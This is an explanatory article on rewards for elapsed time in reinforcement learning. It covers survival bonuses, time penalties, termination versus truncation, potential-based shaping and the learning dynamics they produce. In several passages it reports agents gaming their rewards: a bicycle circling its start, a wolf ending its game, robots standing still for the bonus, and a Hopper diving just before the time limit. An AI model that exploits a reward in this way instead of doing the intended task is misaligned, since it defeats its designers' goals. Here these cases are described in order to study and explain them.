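# Survival bonuses, time penalties and other rewards for elapsed time in reinforcement learning

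## What rewards for elapsed time are and where they are used

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a higher numerical score. In many tasks, part of that score depends on little except the passing of time. For example, a simulated robot may earn a point for every moment it stays upright, or a simulated car may lose a point for every moment it has not reached the top of a hill. Designers routinely add such rewards and penalties, often as a single constant in the code, and the constant's size and sign affect what the program learns to do.

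### Agents, episodes and returns

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. A robot's motors and joints are part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment enters a new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

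More reward here means more in total. An episode is one run of the task, such as one trip through a maze, after which the environment resets and the next run begins afresh. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and it is the quantity that training tries to maximise. Most algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future:

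return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37%. How many seconds those steps take depends on the task. In *dm_control*, which describes DeepMind's software for simulated robots, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) write the discount factor as γ = e^(−h/τ), where h is the length of a step and τ is the time over which a reward's weight falls to 37%. For a simulated robot that acts every 0.008 seconds, a γ of 0.99 makes τ about 0.8 seconds. Halving the step without changing γ also halves τ, so the agent looks only half as far ahead.

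An episode can end by termination or truncation, and the difference matters a good deal for rewards that accrue with time. Termination is caused by what happened in the episode, such as the robot falling or the car arriving, and no reward follows it. Truncation is caused only by a time limit. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the most widely used library of reinforcement learning tasks, illustrates the distinction with a car race of a set number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the agent can cross it on a course that would end in a crash a moment later, because nothing after the line affects its total reward. If crossing the line only truncates the episode, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

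Time limits are used to stop an agent from wandering in circles forever and to give it more varied experience, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. The agent normally cannot observe the time, so a truncation gives it no information about its behaviour. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. After a truncation, the algorithm should therefore keep its estimate for the last state, as if the run had continued, rather than set the value to zero as it would after a termination. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this partial-episode bootstrapping and compares agents trained with and without it.

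Programmers often handle the two endings incorrectly. Older versions of the library returned a single "done" signal for both and recorded the cause in a separate field. In July 2022, the maintainers checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, and found that only one handled the endings correctly. The mistake gives a robot that is balancing perfectly when time runs out the same estimate of future reward as one that has just fallen. However, if the time limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts exactly a minute, the maintainers count reaching it as a termination, and the agent then needs to observe the remaining time.

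### Three kinds of reward for time

A survival bonus is a constant positive reward for every step on which the agent has not failed. Programmers also call it an alive bonus or a healthy reward. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* is a typical case. Its one-legged robot earns 1 on every step while its torso stays high enough and close enough to upright, and the episode terminates when the torso drops too low or tilts too far.

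A time penalty is a constant negative reward for every step until the task ends. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is weaker than gravity on the steeper slopes, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed. It receives a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives. A car that takes 120 steps has a return of −120, and one that doesn't arrive within the 200-step limit has a return of −200.

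An occupancy reward is a reward for every step the agent spends in a chosen set of states. In Reacher, one of a collection of tasks by Tassa and colleagues, the agent earns 1 on each step that the tip of a two-jointed arm is inside a target sphere. Two other tasks in the collection give 1 on each step that a pendulum is within 30° of vertical and 1 on each step that a cup holds a ball. Every episode of these tasks runs for 1,000 steps without terminating early, so the return is the number of steps spent in the chosen states.

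Survival bonuses and occupancy rewards are more alike than their names suggest, because staying upright also means staying within a set of states. In one task from Tassa and colleagues, for example, a hopping robot earns reward for holding its torso above a certain height. The two designs differ in what happens when the robot leaves the rewarded states. Tassa and colleagues' hopper can fall, get up and start earning reward again, whereas a fall in the Gymnasium version ends the episode and therefore all further reward.

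All three rewards share the property on which everything else about them depends. On a given step, the reward does not depend on the action the agent is taking. The upright Hopper gets its 1 whether it pushes off, bends its knee or does nothing, and Mountain Car loses 1 whichever way it accelerates. An action can therefore affect the time-based part of the return only by changing how long something lasts: the episode, or the agent's stay in the states that pay. The action that topples Hopper is expensive because of the points the robot will no longer collect. (Animal learning has a loose relative in the interval schedule, where a response pays only after some time has passed and faster responding earns little more.)

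A constant reward therefore has no influence where actions cannot change how long an episode lasts. In the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, every episode lasts 1,000 steps by default, whatever the running robot does. A survival bonus of 1 per step would add 1,000 to every policy's return and leave their ranking unchanged.

### Values in current benchmarks

The table gives the default settings for six Gymnasium tasks. Besides Hopper and Mountain Car, it covers the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced on top of it, and three more robots: the two-legged *Walker2D*, the four-legged *Ant* and the roughly human-shaped *Humanoid*. Hopper and these three robots run on the MuJoCo physics simulator.

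| Task and version | Reward per step for time | What terminates the episode | Time limit (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, v1 | +1 | Pole more than 12° from upright, or cart more than 2.4 units from the centre | 500 |
| Hopper, v5 | +1 | Torso height 0.7 m or less, or torso tilt of 0.2 radians (about 11°) or more* | 1,000 |
| Walker2D, v5 | +1 | Torso height outside 0.8 to 2.0 m, or torso tilt of 1 radian (about 57°) or more | 1,000 |
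| Ant, v5 | +1 | Torso height outside 0.2 to 1.0 m, or a simulation value that is no longer finite | 1,000 |
| Humanoid, v5 | +5 | Torso height outside 1.0 to 2.0 m | 1,000 |
| Mountain Car, v0 | −1 | Car reaches position 0.5, at the flag | 200 |

*Hopper also terminates if any other observed quantity, such as a joint's speed, reaches 100 in either direction.

The right-hand columns matter as much as the size of the reward, because the termination rule determines what the bonus rewards. Hopper and Walker2D both earn 1 per step, but Walker2D can lean much further before its episode ends. For Ant and Humanoid, the only limit on posture is the height of the torso. A step lasts 0.008 seconds for Hopper and Walker2D, 0.015 for Humanoid and 0.05 for Ant, so a full episode earns the same 1,000 points of bonus over 8 seconds of simulated time for Hopper and 50 for Ant.

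Small details change between versions. Cart Pole gives its point even on the step that ends the episode. The MuJoCo robot environments did the same until version 5, which gives the bonus only on steps where the robot is still healthy. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports that robots learn faster as a result. Cart Pole also has an optional setting that gives 0 on ordinary steps and −1 on the terminating one. The next section shows that this setting is closely related to the default.

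These numbers have been influential, even though the MuJoCo tasks date from 2016, the robot models date from around 2012, and the maintainers themselves say the models are not realistic. The tasks have been standard tests in hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, and the best training algorithms now solve all of them. They are now useful mostly as shared reference points and as templates that people copy when they set up their own robots.

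### How the Hopper reward fits together

A time-based reward is seldom the whole reward. Hopper's has three parts:

reward = 1 + v − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

The 1 is the survival bonus. The v is the robot's forward speed over the step, in metres per second, and is negative if the robot moves backwards. The last part is a control cost, which discourages violent movements. In it, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the torques at the robot's three joints, each between −1 and 1, so the control cost is negligible, at most 0.003 per step. A Hopper that travels at 2 metres per second with all three torques at their limits earns 2.997 on that step, about a third of it for being upright.

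Speed is the distance covered in a step divided by the length of the step, so over an episode the forward part of the reward adds up to 125 points per metre, however fast the robot moves. The bonus adds up to 125 points per second survived, so one second upright is worth as much as one metre of progress. Gymnasium lists 3,800 as the reward threshold for the task. A robot that lasts the full 8 seconds gets 1,000 points from the bonus and needs to average about 2.8 metres per second to reach the threshold. A robot that stood still for the whole episode would also score nearly 1,000.

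The other robots use much the same reward terms in different proportions. Humanoid's bonus is 5 and its forward speed has a weight of 1.25, so staying up earns as much as moving at 4 metres per second. Ant's bonus is 1, but its control cost has a weight of 0.5 spread over eight joints and can reach 4 per step. An agent that picks Ant's torques uniformly at random, as an untrained agent roughly does, incurs an average control cost of about 1.3 per step, which is more than the bonus.

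### Why designers add these terms

Sometimes a reward for elapsed time directly expresses the goal of the task. In Cart Pole, the aim is to keep the pole up for as long as possible, so the agent earns a point per step. A time penalty does the same when the aim is to finish quickly, as in Sutton and Barto's example of a robot that loses 1 point for every step before it escapes a maze. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, make a similar distinction between survival-based tasks, where the agent earns reward by remaining in good states, and task-based ones, where it has something to complete and may be penalized for each step until it does.

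Occupancy rewards also make scores easier to interpret. Tassa and colleagues keep nearly every reward between 0 and 1 and every episode at 1,000 steps, so researchers can plot very different tasks on one scale, and a score below 800 reliably indicates that the agent could do better. In Reacher, the score reflects both how soon the arm reaches the target and how steadily it stays there.

The walking robots are a less straightforward case, because the designer of a Hopper task wants the robot to move, not just to stay upright. The usual reasoning for the bonus is that a fallen robot cannot move, that an untrained agent can learn to stay up before it can learn to travel, and that without a steady reward, the penalties for moving might make a short episode the highest-scoring one. This is plausible, but it means that the bonus rewards a means to the end, which Sutton and Barto advise against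 in general: the reward should tell the agent what to achieve and leave open how, since an agent may otherwise find a way to achieve the subgoal and neglect the goal. Their example is a chess program that learns to take pieces and loses the game. Experiments have to settle whether the bonus is useful despite this risk. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) lists it among eight features of a task's design, including the termination rule and the length of a step, that researchers have studied far less than the learning algorithms.

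## How to calculate what a constant reward per step encourages

Adding the same number c to the reward on every step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if all episodes have the same length, as in Half Cheetah. The ranking also stays the same if episodes never end. With a discount factor γ below 1, the extra reward is then c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) for every policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that, more generally, the constant does not affect which policies are best if all possible continuations from any given state have the same length.

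A constant reward per step can change which behavior is best when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. For example, suppose a maze has one exit 10 steps away and another 20 steps away, with a reward of 1 at either exit and no discounting. The two exits are equally good. If the designer adds 0.1 to every step, the far exit becomes better, with a total reward of 3 compared with 2 for the near exit. If the designer subtracts 0.1 instead, the near exit is better, with a total of 0 compared with −1. With the bonus, an agent that could also stay in the maze forever would earn the most by never leaving.

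The sign of the constant has this effect because the agent receives nothing after termination, so a small positive reward per step gives the agent a reason to stay and a small negative one gives it a reason to leave. Discounting complicates this only slightly. At γ = 0.99 with no bonus, the near exit has the higher return because its reward comes sooner, but a bonus of just over 0.01 per step makes the far exit's return higher.

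The problem is worse for people who learn a reward function from human judgements instead of writing one. Some methods ask people which of two clips of behaviour they prefer, then fit a reward function to the answers. If the clips are equally long, a constant reward per step changes both totals by the same amount, so the answers contain no information about the constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that this caused dramatic problems in its own experiments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that an arbitrary constant can then determine whether ending the episode is desirable. One of its remedies is to treat the task as endless, with the final state looping back to itself forever for a reward of 0.

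### A bonus per step is a penalty for ending

A survival bonus has an exact equivalent that is easier to think about. If the agent receives c on each of T steps and the episode then terminates, the discounted total is:

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c/(1 − γ) − γ^T × c/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the total discounted bonus if the episode never ended. It is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect how they rank. The second term is a single penalty of c/(1 − γ), discounted according to when the episode terminates. A bonus of c per step therefore gives exactly the same ranking of policies as having no bonus and instead a penalty of c/(1 − γ) at termination. This also holds when the length of the episode is partly random, since the two sides are equal for every possible length.

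At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100. Humanoid's bonus of 5 per step is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 500 for falling, which is as much as the robot receives for moving forward at 4 metres per second for 100 steps. The same calculation applies to a time penalty, with a negative c. A penalty of 0.1 per step is equivalent to a reward of 10 for ending the episode, however it ends. In the maze, a bonus of 0.01 per step that never stopped would be worth 1, the same as the reward at the exit.

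The size of the penalty depends heavily on the discount factor γ. Humanoid's fall penalty is 100 at γ = 0.95 and 5,000 at γ = 0.999, so a designer who adjusts γ to improve training also changes the fall penalty, even if the reward code stays the same. The fall penalty also roughly doubles if a designer halves the time step and raises γ so that the agent looks equally far ahead in seconds, unless the bonus per step is also halved.

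The size of the equivalent penalty depends on whether the agent earns the bonus on the last step. The current MuJoCo robots earn no bonus on the step in which they fall, so Humanoid's bonus is equivalent to a reward of −500 on that step. Cart Pole does give its point on the terminating step, so its equivalent penalty is γc/(1 − γ) instead of c/(1 − γ), or 99 instead of 100 at γ = 0.99. Cart Pole also has an optional setting whose only reward is −1 on the terminating step. The default return is 100 plus 99 times the return under this setting, so the two settings rank all policies identically, provided the learning algorithm treats the 500-step limit as a truncation. This is no longer true without discounting, because the optional setting then gives a return of −1 for any fall and the agent has no reason to delay one.

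Undiscounted scores generally need a different calculation. With a limit of N steps, a robot that falls at step T forfeits a total bonus of c(N − T). A Hopper that falls at step 200 loses 800 points from its score, but the fall penalty in the training objective at γ = 0.99 is only 100.

### When moving beats standing still

We can use the fall penalty to calculate when a robot should walk rather than stand still. Let b be the survival bonus and v the extra reward per step from moving, after any control cost. Let h be the fall probability, the moving robot's chance of falling on each step. (The previous section used h for the length of a step.) Standing still is an idle policy, one that collects the time-based reward without attempting the task. If we assume for now that it never fails, its value is b/(1 − γ).

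The moving robot earns b + v on each step and reaches the next step with probability 1 − h. Its value M therefore satisfies M = b + v + γ(1 − h)M, which gives:

M = (b + v)/(1 − γ(1 − h))

Setting M greater than b/(1 − γ) and simplifying leaves a short condition. Moving wins only if:

v > bγh/(1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the fall penalty, discounted by one step and multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so the reward for a step of movement has to exceed the expected fall penalty for that step. If the robot earns no bonus on the step in which it falls, the γ in the numerator disappears and the threshold rises by about 1%.

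| Discount factor γ | Fall probability h | Least v needed, b = 1 | Least v needed, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.495 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 49.95 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 4.995 |

Humanoid earns 1.25 for each metre per second, so a v of 4.95 means moving at about 4 metres per second, a decent running pace for a person. With a fall probability of 0.001, a slow walk of 0.4 metres per second is enough. A fall probability of 0.01 means a fall every 100 steps on average, or every 1.5 seconds for Humanoid. An agent that still walks clumsily early in training can therefore face a threshold it can't reach, even if a skilled walker would clear it easily. Trained agents do sometimes end up standing still, as the section on choosing a survival bonus describes.

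The bonus also affects how the agent moves. Suppose a robot has two gaits, a slow one that earns 1 per step with a fall probability of 0.001 and a fast one that earns 3 per step with a fall probability of 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the fast gait is best if the bonus is below about 1.5, the slow gait is best between about 1.5 and 10, and standing still is best above about 10. So a robot that walks timidly may have a milder form of the problem that makes other robots stand still.

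The condition rests on several assumptions. The fall probability and the reward for moving are constant, nothing follows a fall, and a time limit counts as a truncation. It also compares the policies' true values, whereas a learning algorithm has only estimates. The assumption that standing never fails is probably the most doubtful, especially for a robot with one leg. If standing has its own fall probability h₀, moving wins if:

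v > bγ(h − h₀)/(1 − γ(1 − h₀))

With b = 5, γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, a risk of 0.005 per step while standing still lowers the threshold from 4.95 to about 1.66. If moving is safer than standing still, as it is on a bicycle, the threshold is negative and the bonus alone encourages movement.

The better policy under the discounted objective can get a lower reported score. Suppose the survival bonus is b = 5 per step, the chance of falling while walking is h = 0.001 per step, and episodes are limited to 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, a gait that earns 1 per step on top of the bonus beats standing still, since the break-even value is 0.495. But the walking robot has only a 37% chance of lasting the full episode and survives 632 steps on average, so its mean undiscounted score is about 3,800, against 5,000 for standing still. This matters to a designer who judges agents by total score, because training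 at γ = 0.99 puts less weight on a fall than that score does.

### When quitting beats continuing

With a time penalty, the question is instead when an agent should give up and end the episode. Let d be the size of the penalty per step, R the reward for reaching the goal and F any extra penalty for ending the episode in failure. Assume the agent can deliberately fail in one step, and that each step it spends trying has a probability g of reaching the goal.

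Quitting has a value of −d − F. The value C of continuing satisfies C = −d + gR + γ(1 − g)C, so:

C = (gR − d)/(1 − γ(1 − g))

Continuing wins if C is greater than −d − F, which rearranges to:

gR + F(1 − γ(1 − g)) > γ(1 − g)d

The condition compares quitting now with trying for one more step first. The extra step gives the agent a chance g of receiving the goal reward. It also postpones the failure penalty, or avoids it if the agent succeeds, and the second term is the resulting gain. The drawback is that the agent incurs d again on the following step if it has not succeeded.

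If there is no failure penalty, the condition reduces to R > γd(1 − g)/g. Here (1 − g)/g is the average number of unsuccessful steps before the goal, so the goal reward must exceed roughly the total penalty the agent receives on the way. If the goal is a known n steps away and there is no discounting, the corresponding condition is R + F > d(n − 1).

The value of g depends on the agent's current ability. An untrained agent hardly ever reaches the goal, so its g is close to zero and the reward R barely matters, however large the designer makes it. At g = 0, continuing is better than quitting only if F is greater than γd/(1 − γ), which is the bounty on ending the episode, discounted by one step. With a time penalty of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a failure penalty of more than 9.9 removes the incentive to quit at every level of ability. The section on time penalties describes a simulated wolf that learned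 to end its game instead of pursuing its task.

All of this assumes that the agent can end the episode without completing the task. In Mountain Car, only reaching the flag terminates the episode, so a penalty per step encourages the right behaviour.

### Potential-based shaping and its condition on endings

The c/(1 − γ) rule is closely related to an older result about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can go badly wrong. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the result, Klassen (2016) describes how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

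In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of extra reward avoids such changes. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with the discounting arranged so that the two cancel. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can change that term, so the best policy is the same with and without the extra reward. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, since every policy's value shifts by the same amount. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also states the theorem's converse, that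 no other form of extra reward for transitions is sure to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor and adding a constant.

A constant reward also has this form. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), the extra reward on each step is exactly c (Müller and Kudenko, 2025, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). The maze has already shown that a survival bonus can change the best policy, although this result seems to imply that it never can.

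The explanation lies in how episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the sum for an episode that stops in state s_N after N steps:

shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent never leaves the last state, so nothing cancels that state's potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) explains that this leftover term is dangerous because the agent's actions help to determine the last state and so influence the term. If the potential is constant, the term depends on the number of steps but not on which state is last. Setting Φ to −c/(1 − γ) gives the original return plus c/(1 − γ) − γ^N c/(1 − γ), which is the equivalence derived earlier for the survival bonus. The fall penalty is the final term in this expression, the uncancelled potential of the last state.

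Grześ illustrates the general problem with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second exit is better, but with the shaping reward the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it should choose the first exit at any discount factor above about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but found that this doesn't work because the differences in potential just before the end still count. Similarly, withholding a survival bonus on the step in which the robot falls leaves the fall penalty in place. To cancel the penalty, the designer would have to give c/(1 − γ) on the terminating step instead of the usual c, so a falling Humanoid would receive 500.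 A designer who wants the robot to stay upright wouldn't do this. The calculation is more useful for a time penalty, where it shows how large a penalty for deliberate failure is needed to cancel the bounty.

The condition on endings was added to the theorem later. Bahrpeyma credits it to Grześ and states the 1999 result for continuing tasks with discounting, where a constant reward would continue after a fall. According to Grześ, the 1999 paper required the shaping rewards in goal states to be zero when there is no discounting, but did not address the potentials of those states. Müller and Kudenko note that a later paper on shifting all rewards by a constant also omits the condition.

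They also apply the condition to episodes cut off by a time limit. This is correct for an algorithm that sets the value of the last state to zero. An algorithm that keeps its value estimate for that state treats the episode as continuing, so the potential leaves no extra term to cancel.

The algorithm in *Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) also has to treat the end of an episode differently from other states. It learns only the differences between states' values, because adding a constant to all values leaves the choice of action unchanged. But termination has a fixed value of zero, so comparing it with another state requires that state's absolute value, which the algorithm does not have. The paper therefore derives separate learning rules for transitions that end an episode.

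### Terminal values under constant rewards

So far, the value of having terminated has been zero. A designer can also give the terminal state a value V of its own, for example by attaching a large reward or penalty to it. For a constant reward c per step, the discounted return of an episode of T steps is then:

return = c/(1 − γ) + γ^T × (V − c/(1 − γ))

Since γ^T shrinks as the episode gets longer, the sign of the bracket determines whether longer episodes have higher or lower returns. They have higher returns if V is below c/(1 − γ) and lower returns if V is above it.

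Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a theorem about when discounting preserves the designer's intentions. They take the undiscounted sum of the step rewards, without V, as the true objective and assume that the task has no randomness. For a positive constant reward, the discounted return ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective if V is below c/(1 − γ), and in exactly the reverse order if V is above it. For a negative constant reward, the orders agree if V is above c/(1 − γ) and are reversed if V is below it. (The theorem as printed has the orders agreeing in this last case as well, but the algebra gives a reversal, and so does the paper's own description of the result.)

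With a terminal value of zero, the rewards in Cart Pole and Mountain Car rank policies correctly at any discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the ranking would reverse only if the terminal value were above 100 in Cart Pole or below −100 in Mountain Car. A penalty of more than 100 for reaching the flag would therefore teach the car to avoid it.

A terminal value of zero is not always safe when rewards vary from step to step. Yin and colleagues construct a task with two non-terminal states. Moving from the first to the second gives a reward of −1. From the second, the agent can terminate for a reward of −1 or return to the first for a reward of γ. Going round forever loses 1 − γ on every lap, so the undiscounted total falls without limit, whereas terminating gives a total of −2. But the discounted return from the first state is −1 for going round forever and −1 − γ for terminating,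 so an agent maximising discounted return should go round forever, however close γ is to 1. A terminal value of 2/γ corrects this. Yin and colleagues recommend tuning the terminal value, making it lower when the rewards are positive and higher when they are negative.

The restriction to tasks without randomness also matters. Suppose one policy always survives 100 steps, while another survives either 10 or 300 with equal probability. With a bonus of 1 per step and a terminal value of zero, the second policy survives longer on average, at 155 steps. But at γ = 0.99 its expected discounted return is only 52, against 63 for the first policy, because the later bonuses in a long life are heavily discounted.

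A designer may also want to maximise the probability of surviving for a given number of steps, rather than the average lifespan. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) derives a reward from a lower bound on that probability. The reward for each step is the logarithm of the chance of surviving it, which is 0 for a safe step and about −0.01 for a step with a 1% risk of death. Like the fall penalty, this reward penalises the agent roughly in proportion to the risk it takes, but it does so on every risky step, including those the agent survives. Calculating it requires a known survival probability for each state, whereas a constant bonus requires only a way to detect that the agent has failed.

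## How learning algorithms respond to reward that says little about the action

The calculations so far compare whole policies, but a learning algorithm has to improve a policy one action at a time. A constant reward helps little with this, because an action affects the total reward only by changing how long the episode lasts.

### The advantage of an action

Many algorithms compare actions by their advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the actions the policy might pick. The advantage is then:

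A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The current step's survival bonus, c, adds the same amount to Q for every action and to V, so it cancels in the advantage, Q − V, leaving only the action's effect on later bonuses. Suppose a robot following the policy falls with probability h on each step. While it is upright, its expected discounted bonuses total B = c/(1 − γ(1 − h)). If an action raises the chance of falling on this step by Δ above the policy's average, the bonus contributes −γΔB to that action's advantage. If the choice of action doesn't affect when the robot falls, the bonus contributes nothing.

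This term grows as the robot gets better at balancing, so the bonus pushes the robot more strongly towards caution. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, B is 100 for a robot that otherwise never falls, and an action that adds one percentage point to the risk of falling lowers the expected return by 0.99. For a robot that falls on 5% of steps, B is about 17 and the same added risk lowers the expected return by 0.17.

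Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, express the same dependence as a probability. In their framework, an agent that breaks a limit, such as one on joint torque, risks losing all its later reward. They prove that adding a constant κ to every reward changes the objective, scaled by 1 − γ, by exactly κ times the probability that the agent survives to a randomly drawn time, which is 99 steps away on average when γ = 0.99. In rewards of the form 1 minus an effort cost, which they use for a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, the 1 is therefore a survival bonus, even if it was added to keep rewards positive.

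### Policy gradients and baselines

A policy-gradient algorithm runs the policy and adjusts the probability of each action according to the return that followed it. The simplest version multiplies the gradient of the logarithm of each action's probability by that return and averages over many samples. With a survival bonus, nearly all returns are positive, so the algorithm pushes up the probability of nearly every action it samples, including bad ones.

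On average, these pushes cancel, because one action's probability can rise only if others fall. For any number K that is the same for all actions:

Σ π(a|s) × ∇log π(a|s) × K = K × ∇Σ π(a|s) = K × ∇1 = 0

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. A constant part of the return therefore adds variance to the gradient estimate but no bias. Suppose a policy picks between two actions with equal probability and has one adjustable parameter, for which the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. The actions have returns of 101 and 99, both of which include a bonus of 100 that neither action affects. A sample of the first action gives a gradient estimate of 50.5, and a sample of the second gives −49.5. The average is the correct gradient, 0.5, but the standard deviation is 50. The algorithm would need to average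 10,000 samples to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient. If it first subtracts 100 from each return, every sample gives exactly 0.5.

The number subtracted is called a baseline. It is usually a learned estimate of V(s), and subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage. This removes the bonus only if the estimate of V(s) is accurate. Early in training, a value network typically outputs numbers close to zero, so every action appears to have a large positive advantage. Many implementations reduce the problem by also subtracting the average advantage in each batch of data.

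The algorithm that learns only differences between states' values, mentioned in the previous section, has a similar problem. It sets the value of the first state in each stretch of experience to zero, which adds an offset to all the advantages in that stretch. Höftmann and colleagues prove that the offset leaves the average gradient unchanged but can increase its variance. The offset is proportional to the first state's true value, so a survival bonus makes it larger. For a Humanoid that never falls, the bonus alone adds 500 to that value at γ = 0.99, and with common settings the offset is about 84 on most steps. To counter this, the paper compares the starting states with one another, so that the offsets average roughly zero across a batch.

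With few samples, this kind of noise can make an agent more likely to repeat an action that had no effect on the reward, a little like superstitious behaviour in animals.

### Bootstrapping at time limits

To learn V(s), most algorithms use bootstrapping, which means that their own estimate for the next state stands in for all the rewards after it. If a step earns r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves V(s) towards this target:

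target = r + γV(s′), or just r if the episode terminated

An algorithm that treats a truncation as a termination uses r alone as its target at the time limit, which leaves out any later bonuses. Because the agent normally cannot observe the time, this lowers the value estimate of whatever state it was in. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that stays in one state for a whole episode of T steps. To the agent, each step appears to have a 1/T chance of ending the episode. With a bonus of 1, a limit of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the value estimate for that state settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91 instead of 100. At γ = 0.999, it settles at about 500 instead of 1,000.

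The error matters because it differs between states, and the advantage depends only on differences in value. It lowers the value of the states in which agents run out of time, and only agents that rarely fall reach those states. This fits the paper's experiments, in which standard agents often learned well at first and then stopped improving as they reached the time limit more often.

The experiments used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, with ten random seeds per task. For tasks in which the time limit is part of the problem, the researchers gave the agent the remaining time as an extra input. Across 19 simulated control tasks, this made training more stable and improved scores, especially without discounting, where PPO without the time input often diverged. In a Hopper task limited to 300 steps, the agent with the time input learned to dive forwards just before the end, when falling would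 no longer reduce its total reward. Without the time input or discounting, one agent learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus.

For tasks that should continue indefinitely, the remedy was partial-episode bootstrapping, which keeps γV(s′) in the target when a time limit cuts an episode short. Hopper and Walker2D agents trained this way on 300-step episodes did much better than standard agents in tests of up to a million steps. One Hopper agent kept hopping for all million steps, more than two hours of simulated time.

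With a time penalty, the mistake has the opposite effect, because running out of time appears to end the penalty. The paper tested this in a maze with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, using an algorithm that learned from random samples of past experience stored in a buffer. Earlier researchers had found that large buffers badly slowed learning in this maze. With correct bootstrapping, learning was much faster and the buffer's size hardly mattered. Large buffers had probably slowed learning because the places where an agent runs out of time change as it improves, which makes its old records of those endings misleading.

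Reda and colleagues replicated the benefit in 2020 with TD3, an algorithm that learns the values of actions from stored experience. They used a different physics simulator and ran each setting ten times. The gains were largest for Ant and Half Cheetah, which reach the time limit more often than the other robots.

Current libraries distinguish time limits from failures. In mjlab, a library for training simulated robots, the designer registers each ending condition separately and marks time limits with `time_out=True`, so that the training code treats them as truncations, according to the library's *Terminations* documentation. If the designer omits this setting, the time limit counts as a failure.

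### Shifted rewards and initial values

A constant reward can affect learning even when it doesn't change which policy is best. Algorithms such as DQN estimate Q for each action, typically starting near zero, and usually pick the action with the highest estimate. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that adding b to every reward raises all the true values by b/(1 − γ) but not the initial estimates. This is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting all the estimates at −b/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from every reward is like starting each estimate at 50.

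Optimistic estimates encourage exploration. When the agent tries an action, the estimate for that action falls towards the true value, so the untried actions look better and the agent tries them next. A positive shift in the reward discourages exploration, because the estimate for the first action the agent tries rises above the others and the agent has less reason to try anything else.

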